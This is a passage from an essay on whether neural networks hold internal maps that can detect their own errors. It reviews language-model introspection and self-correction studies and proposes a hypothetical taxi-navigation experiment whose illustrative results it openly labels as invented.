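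The gap seems to come largely from the kind of text developers use to train chatbots. In most of the ordinary training sets Tsui examined, at least half of the examples contained no words such as "wait" or "however". In two training sets of worked reasoning, the typical example contained 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 worked-reasoning examples reduced one model's blind spot by 76%, although few of the examples were about mathematics. Reasoning models had only a small blind spot, and some did better at correcting their own mistakes than the user's.

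Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. This shows that the model can often find a mistake when prompted to recheck. It doesn't establish that the model had already detected the mistake, because the added word is itself a hint that something is wrong.

In two models, Tsui also found a direction in the activations that distinguishes the model's own words from the user's. Shifting the activations towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own mistakes, while shifting them in a random direction generally had little effect. Adding "Wait" barely moved the activations along this direction, so there seem to be at least two separate ways to prompt a correction. Both concern whether the model reviews what it has written. A model could therefore miss its own mistakes even if its knowledge of the subject were perfect, as a person can when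 she skims her own essay.

The experimenter planted these mistakes as slips, which contradict what the model has stored. An error in the map itself would go undetected. If the model has wrongly stored the distance to the library as 400 metres, it will write 400 and find no conflict. If a user suggests 400, the model will accept it, because it checks the suggestion against the same faulty map.

Tsui's results for natural mistakes fit this. Tsui showed models mistakes that they had made and left uncorrected, but attributed the mistakes to a user. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The rest might be map errors, other gaps in knowledge or further failures to check. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models knew enough to catch.

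A model needs information from outside its map to find a fault in it. A chatbot that can use tools could get this from a route planner that gives a distance of 1,200 metres. Because the result comes from outside, the model's tendency to overlook its own mistakes should be less of an obstacle. But the model might just copy the new number into its answer, as it could with a prompt about Kraków, or reject the number because it conflicts with the map. It would have detected a map error only if the conflict changed how it treated its own layout, for instance by making it also check the distance from the library to the market. A better answer after using a tool doesn't show which of these happened.

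### Disowning a word

The closest thing to a learned comparator in a language model appears in an experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The experimenters showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. They wrote the model's answer themselves, using a random word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The models typically said it was an accident.

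A model could reach this conclusion by rereading the conversation and judging that "bread" was an unlikely answer. It could also retrieve its earlier activations, which contain something like a prediction of what it was about to say, and compare them with the word that appeared. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenters added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations before the word appeared, without changing the text. The model then disowned the word less often. In one example, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

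They repeated this with 50 random pairs of sentences and words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest effect, though many of the other models showed it too. Adding the vector later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, didn't have a similar effect. The model's verdict therefore depends partly on its state before the word appeared, as we would expect if it compares a prediction with what it received.

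The planted vector might instead have changed how the model interpreted the sentence, making "bread" a more natural response. The experimenters partly guarded against this by checking that the model could still copy the sentence correctly. But a person can copy a sentence perfectly while thinking about bread, so the check doesn't rule out a subtler change in interpretation.

If the comparison is genuine, the model uses an error signal to change what it says. The error is in the output, where the word that appears isn't the one the model was about to produce. The model compares one of its internal states with words that appear to be its own, and neither has to represent anything outside the conversation. As far as the experiment shows, the model makes this comparison only when asked.

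The planted vector is itself an error, and the model mostly fails to detect it. In another experiment in the same study, the experimenters told the model that they might plant a thought and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials. It never reported one in the 100 trials without a planted thought. This experiment worked best at a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, whereas the experiment with "bread" worked best just over halfway. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, and success at one is weak evidence for the other.

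In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the planted-thought experiment on large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify the planted concept. When they guessed, they tended to name common, concrete things. They seem to have a mechanism that detects unusual activations but provides little information about the cause.

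An alarm like this wouldn't respond to most map errors. If training has put the library in the wrong place, the activations for that place are normal for the model and wouldn't trigger the alarm. If a faulty map did lead to unusual activations, perhaps because a text contradicted it, the alarm might meet Gładziejewski's requirement, which is only that the mechanism react to a reliable indicator of error. But the alarm couldn't identify whether the library, the harbour or the traveller was in the wrong place, so the model would need another way to determine what to correct.

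## How the test could be run

Several published experiments address some of Gładziejewski's four conditions, but none seems to test all four on the same network. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, trained GPT-2, a small transformer, on random walks through grids of 16 junctions. They found a layout in its activations and worked out when the network could rely on it, but they never made the layout wrong. Sun (2026), in *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models*, created mismatches between an agent's map and a maze, but had built the map into the agent. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, disturbed a language model's activations and watched it correct itself. Removing some of the activity behind the corrections made them rarer, but the disturbance did not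 involve a layout.

A single experiment could combine these steps. Nobody has run the one proposed below, and its results are invented except where a sentence names a study.

### A city of 25 junctions

The network drives a simulated taxi around a city with five rows of five junctions. Each junction has a permanent landmark, such as a library or a fountain. Every city has the same 25 landmarks, but a program places them at random, so there are about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible cities and the network can't memorise them. In each new city, the taxi first makes 250 random moves while the network predicts the next landmark. Then the network gets the name of a goal and has to drive there.

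The random walks are important because the training task affected how well Baumgartner and colleagues' networks generalised. The network trained on random walks predicted 98.3% of next steps correctly on grids larger than any in its training. The networks trained to produce shortest routes generalised much worse and kept depending on the list of past moves.

The network should be recurrent, so that it can't look back at the exploration and its only memory of this particular city is in its current activations. Such a memory can be useful: in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), experimenters gave one blind agent's memory to a second, whose path was then within 15% of the shortest one.

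Three details of the training will matter later:

- One move in fifty takes the taxi the wrong way, so the network has a reason to check its position against the landmarks.
- On one visit in fifty, a temporary landmark, such as a circus tent, hides the permanent one. It has gone by the next visit.
- In one city in twenty, two landmarks exchange places after the exploration. Nothing tells the network that this has happened.

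The exchanges follow a rule so that a network that finds the wrong landmark can work out where the right one has gone. In Sun's maze, remembering earlier changes helped the agent predict new ones only when the changes followed a pattern. When they were random, its predictions stayed about 50% accurate however much experience it had.

### Finding the layout

After the exploration, the experimenter trains a linear probe to read each landmark's junction from the memory. She tests it on new cities, where guessing would be right 4% of the time.

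She also needs a control task, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. She trains another probe on false labels, in this case by pairing each memory with the layout of a different city, and calculates

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

If the real probe scores 88% and the control probe 4%, the selectivity is 84 percentage points. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives an example of the mistake this comparison prevents. A probe on a Llama model seemed to recover an object's colour, with the right answer among its top ten 82.4% of the time, but the control probe scored 88.2%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well without using any information about the particular object. The finding failed the same check in all six models tested.

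Even a selective probe can supply part of the structure itself. A classifier with 25 numbered answers finds 25 separate facts in the memory, but the grid connecting the junctions exists only in the experimenter's table. She should therefore train a second probe to read coordinates, using the landmarks at 20 of the junctions, and test it on the other five. In the random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues, a linear probe for coordinates reached an R² of about 0.93, and the directions for the two coordinates were nearly perpendicular. Both of the experimenter's probes should be simple, because a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) attributes this result to Sutter and colleagues.

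The network's predictions can show what layout it has learned without the use of a probe. If the taxi returns to the bakery by a street it has never used and the network predicts "bakery", it must have inferred where the street leads. *MapFormer* (2025) scores its networks only on such return visits, because randomly placed landmarks can't be predicted on a first visit.

If the probes find nothing, the experimenter can't conclude that there is no map. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property isn't linearly readable at the point she probed.

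### Damaging the layout by degrees

Next, she edits the memory so that the probe reads some landmarks at the wrong junctions, and counts how many trips still reach their goal. For comparison, she makes random edits of the same size that don't affect the probe's reading. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) describes a similar comparison for a recurrent agent, in which the experimenters randomise either the dimensions that seem to guide navigation or the remaining ones. If the network uses the layout, the results might look like this:

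| Landmarks moved in the memory | Remaining match | Successful trips, layout edited | Successful trips, random edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 80% | 76% | 94% |
| 10 | 60% | 57% | 92% |
| 15 | 40% | 38% | 91% |

Success falls in step with the match, as it should on structural accounts. But 25 unrelated entries could produce the same figures, since a trip fails whenever the memory has its goal in the wrong place. To test whether the relations matter, the experimenter can shift every landmark in the memory one junction east, along with the taxi's own position. Every entry is now wrong, but the distances and directions between them are still right. If the network uses those relations, the taxi should reach its goals as before. (She would have to use cities with an empty column to make room for the shift.)

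The edits might also have caused the failures in the table by damaging the network. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that a wide range of editing methods often produce unnatural states. Gładziejewski allows for altering his car's groove, its track or both, which suggests a check. After moving ten landmarks in the memory, the experimenter moves the real ones to match. This wouldn't help if the edit had only damaged the network, so if success returns to about 95%, the edit gave the network a coherent map of a different city.

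She can also measure how unusual the edited state is. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares the change caused by each edit with the natural variation among activations at the same position in the text, then repeats the edits at the next position. The changes there were about as unusual but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so unusual activations alone couldn't explain the result.

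### Driving without landmarks

To test decoupling, the experimenter gives the network a starting junction and a goal, then has it produce the whole route before the taxi moves. She could make the decoupling strong by deleting the simulated city and checking the route against a saved copy afterwards.

The experimenter should choose pairs of junctions that the taxi didn't travel directly between during exploration, so that the network can't repeat a remembered stretch of the route. The network should also predict the landmarks along the way. Someone who knows only that the library is north-east of the station can set off in the right direction but can't name what they will pass.

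The exploration has to be long enough for a map to be useful. The random-walk network of Baumgartner and colleagues scored 100% after two or three steps. At that stage it had a strong tendency to reverse its last move, which probably explains the perfect score. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to above 96% after more than 30.

### Two ways to make the map wrong

Once the exploration is over, the experimenter can swap the library and the fountain either in the city or in the network's memory. In both cases, the taxi drives to the location stored in memory for the library and finds the fountain there.

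Changing the city leaves the memory in a natural state, but the network might detect the change without using the layout. For instance, it might have stored a fragment of the walk in which the library came straight after the bakery. If the researcher instead edits only the layout that the probe found, and the network produces an error signal, the signal must depend on what she edited. But this edit may put the memory in an unnatural state. Using both methods on the same network helps because neither weakness easily explains a signal that appears in both cases.

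She must also check that the edit has removed the library from its old place in the memory. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* found that activating a connection changed a network's path more reliably than suppressing one. An incomplete edit could leave the library in two places at once, and the network might respond to that contradiction before any landmark appeared.

Suppose the library was in the middle of a row and the fountain was at the western end, and the experimenter swapped them in the city. When the taxi reaches the middle of the row and sees the fountain, this could mean either that the map is wrong or that the taxi is lost. The taxi's next moves can show whether the network corrects its map or its estimate of where the taxi is.

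| What the taxi does next | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Stops | The network ignored the landmark |
| Goes two junctions east | It corrected its position, as if the taxi were at the western end |
| Goes two junctions west | It corrected its map, and now has the library at the western end |

The experimenter should also include trials in which she secretly moves the taxi to the fountain and leaves the city unchanged, because going east would be right in those trials. One landmark isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, as with the robot that measured its distance from the harbour, so a good network might reasonably try either correction first.

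Some exchanges should involve landmarks that the taxi only passes on its way, because an error signal that appears only when the taxi is about to turn may just be preparation for turning. In Sun's experiment, predicting a change saved the agent an average of 7.56 seconds when the change made its current decision wrong, but made no difference in the 15 matched episodes where the decision was still right. For the taxi, a misplaced landmark on the way should trigger the error signal without changing the route.

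### A circus in front of the library

A misplaced landmark is also unexpected, so a signal that responds to it might respond to anything unexpected. The temporary landmarks control for this. If there is a circus tent at the library when the taxi arrives, the input is improbable, but the network's map is still right.

The two observations have to be equally improbable. If there are 200 temporary landmarks and one of them appears on 2% of visits, the probability of any particular one is

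0.02 / 200 = 0.0001

The network predicts the next landmark at every step, so the experimenter can look up the probability it gave to the landmark that appeared. She then compares only trials in which the network gave the fountain and the circus tent about the same probability. Some of the temporary landmarks should also have appeared elsewhere during the exploration, because the network has seen the fountain before and the signal might respond to any familiar object in a new place.

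*A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) analyses 18 ways of measuring surprise. Some measure how badly an observation was predicted, and others are designed to detect changes in the environment. When trials have equal probabilities, they score the same on the simplest measure of prediction, so any remaining difference in the signal needs another explanation.

Neuroscientists have used the same kind of control on people. In a task described in *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, participants watched dots that usually appeared in one part of a circle. Sometimes a dot in a new colour appeared somewhere else, which meant that later dots would appear there too. At other times a grey dot appeared in an unexpected place, and the next dots returned to the usual area. Only one region, towards the front of the brain, was significantly more active when people had to update their expectations.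 However, *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* notes that signals from part of this region reflected updating in two studies and surprise in another. The taxi experiment would therefore need more than one surprise control, such as fog that hides the landmark completely.

### Scoring the signal

To find a signal, the experimenter trains a linear probe to distinguish misplaced landmarks from ordinary visits, using the activations just after a landmark appears in half of the trials. She then tests the probe on the other half and counts hits, in which the signal appears for a misplaced landmark, and false alarms, in which it appears when the map is right.

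Psychologists use a measure of sensitivity that takes both rates into account, so a signal that is always on gains nothing from its perfect hit rate:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes about 0.84 and 20% becomes about −0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the signal doesn't distinguish the two kinds of trial at all. With invented results for 200 trials of each kind, the scores might be:

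| Comparison for the misplaced landmarks | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visits | 80% | 20% | 1.68 |
| Temporary landmarks | 80% | 75% | 0.17 |

The signal appears to distinguish map errors well from ordinary visits, but it is almost useless for distinguishing them from equally improbable temporary landmarks. The d′ for the second comparison would have a standard error of about 0.14, so it isn't clearly different from zero. The claim that the network detects map errors fails because the signal tracks surprise. If the false-alarm rate for temporary landmarks had been 25%, d′ would have been 1.52 and the claim would have passed this test.

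A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite, so researchers apply a small standard correction, as *Rescaling confidence* (2026) notes in a study of how language models report confidence. Comparing networks requires more care because, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) warns, how well a system judges its own answers depends heavily on how well it performs the task. Similarly, a network with a less precise map has weaker expectations for an error to violate, so a lower d′ could be due to the map rather than the error-detection mechanism.

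### Taking the signal away

Even if a signal passes the surprise control, the experimenter may be able to read it without the network using it. To check, she removes the signal when the taxi finds the fountain and sees whether the taxi still sets off for the library's new location. If re-routing falls from 78% of trials to 15%, while ordinary trips succeed as often as before, the network was using the signal. She should also try the reverse, adding the signal on an ordinary visit to see whether the taxi leaves a good route.

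McKenzie and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, while pushing its activations towards an unrelated topic. The model sometimes broke off with a phrase like "wait, that's not right" and started again. When they switched off 26 features associated with these corrections, the share of answers containing a new attempt fell from 7.4% to 5.5%. Switching off random features didn't reduce the share, and the model's first attempts were no worse. The features therefore contribute to the corrections, but most corrections still happened with them switched off.

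If removing the signal has little or no effect, that wouldn't prove that the network can do without the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues that removing a single direction isn't a test of necessity. After removing the signal, the experimenter should train a new probe to check whether the same information can still be read from the remaining activity.

A correction to the map should also last. *RolloutFaith* (2026) tests edits to networks that predict video by running matched copies with the same events, actions and random noise. It measures both the immediate effect of an edit and how much of that effect remains later. The experimenter could copy the taxi's network in the same way, remove the signal from one copy, and send both taxis to the library again from another part of the city. If only the intact network drives straight to the library's new location, the signal did more than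 change one turn.

### What each result would mean

| Result | Gładziejewski's conditions | Exploited correspondence | Detection required | Sceptics of maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe finds the layout, but damaging it changes nothing | Not met | No representation | No representation | A correlation |
| Success depends on the layout, but only with landmarks in view | Decoupling not shown | Representation | Undecided | Detectors |
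| The layout works without landmarks, but the signal responds equally to surprise | Three met | Representation | No evidence of representation | A causal mechanism |
| The signal is specific to map errors, but removing it changes nothing | Three met | Representation | No evidence of representation | A causal mechanism |
| Removing the specific signal stops re-routing | All met | Representation | Requirement met | A causal mechanism with an alarm |

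Shea and Williams would consider the question settled once the network's success depends on the layout's match with the city. For them, the later steps only describe what else the network can do. They and Bickhard could agree on every measurement and still disagree about the middle rows. Bickhard would count the last result as error detection, but he would deny that the memory gets its content from matching the city.

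Facchin could accept all five results and compare the network to his smoke detector. But one of his objections to maps in the brain wouldn't apply here, because the memory holds all 25 places at once. He would also have to explain why the taxi still reaches its goals when every entry has moved but the relations between entries haven't changed.

### A signal that training put there

Two landmarks swap places in some of the training cities, so training rewards the network for detecting the swap. The error signal still counts, because none of the four conditions concerns where a mechanism came from, and natural selection presumably gave animals theirs. But the experiment would show only that a network can have an internal map with error detection, not that networks develop one without being trained to detect errors.

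A second network, trained in cities that never change, would test that. It couldn't learn where a missing landmark has moved, so the experimenter would look for a specific signal and for any change of course, such as a search of nearby junctions. The original network should also be tested on a fault that never occurred in training, such as a closed street. A general check on the map should respond to this too, but a learned response to exchanged landmarks probably wouldn't.

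The experimenter shouldn't train the network to announce map errors, because it might learn to produce the announcement without using it to drive. McKenzie and colleagues found something similar when they trained a smaller Llama model on artificial examples of self-correction. The model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts were no more successful.

### The same test on a language model

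A language model could learn the city from a description in its prompt. The experimenter would then have to cut off the model's access to that description partway through the network. Baumgartner and colleagues cut off access to earlier moves by setting their activations to zero at the input to one layer at a time. When the random-walk network had to complete a loop of four or more moves, it almost always failed if they did this in the early layers, but always succeeded if they did it at layer 8 or later. By then, the network had gathered the information it needed into its other activations.

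Editing is also harder, because unedited tokens can carry the true layout into later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* notes this problem with the Othello edits. To move the library, she would probably have to edit every token that contains information about its location, across several layers.

The map may also be too imprecise to show small changes. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes on a language model that moved around grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. On average, the probes placed the agent and its goal less than two squares from their true positions, and the decoded maps became much less accurate after the model reasoned about its next step. If the library moved by one square, the change would be hard to distinguish from the probe's error.

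To control for surprise, the experimenter can write two versions of a story and adjust the wording until the model assigns the same probability to both continuations. In one version, the taxi might arrive at the library's corner and find the fountain, and in the other it might find a brass band in front of the library.

She could also ask the model whether anything is wrong with its map, but she would have to count false positives as well as correct detections. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a model at first almost never reported that the experimenters had planted a concept in its earlier activations. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Without the false-positive figure, it would be unclear whether the document had simply made the model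 more willing to say yes.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, use a stricter design that would suit maps well. They keep the text fixed, plant a concept in the model's activations at one of ten positions or at none, and ask the model to name the position or report no change. They trace its answers to two small groups of attention heads. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces a similar pathway, in which a planted concept activates features that suppress the model's default answer of "No". For the city, the experimenter could move one of ten landmarks in the model's activations, or none, then give the model an accurate account of a drive past all ten. The model could name the moved landmark only by finding where its layout of the city disagrees with the text.

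If the model corrects its answer during the drive, she still has to find out whether the text alone prompted the correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an undisturbed model the beginning of an off-topic answer, it corrected itself in 7% to 13.5% of cases, more often than the disturbed model did. The model was therefore largely responding to the text when it started again. In the city test, she should give an unedited model the same account and the same wrong answer. If it corrects the answer just as often, the edited model's correction is not evidence that it checked its map.
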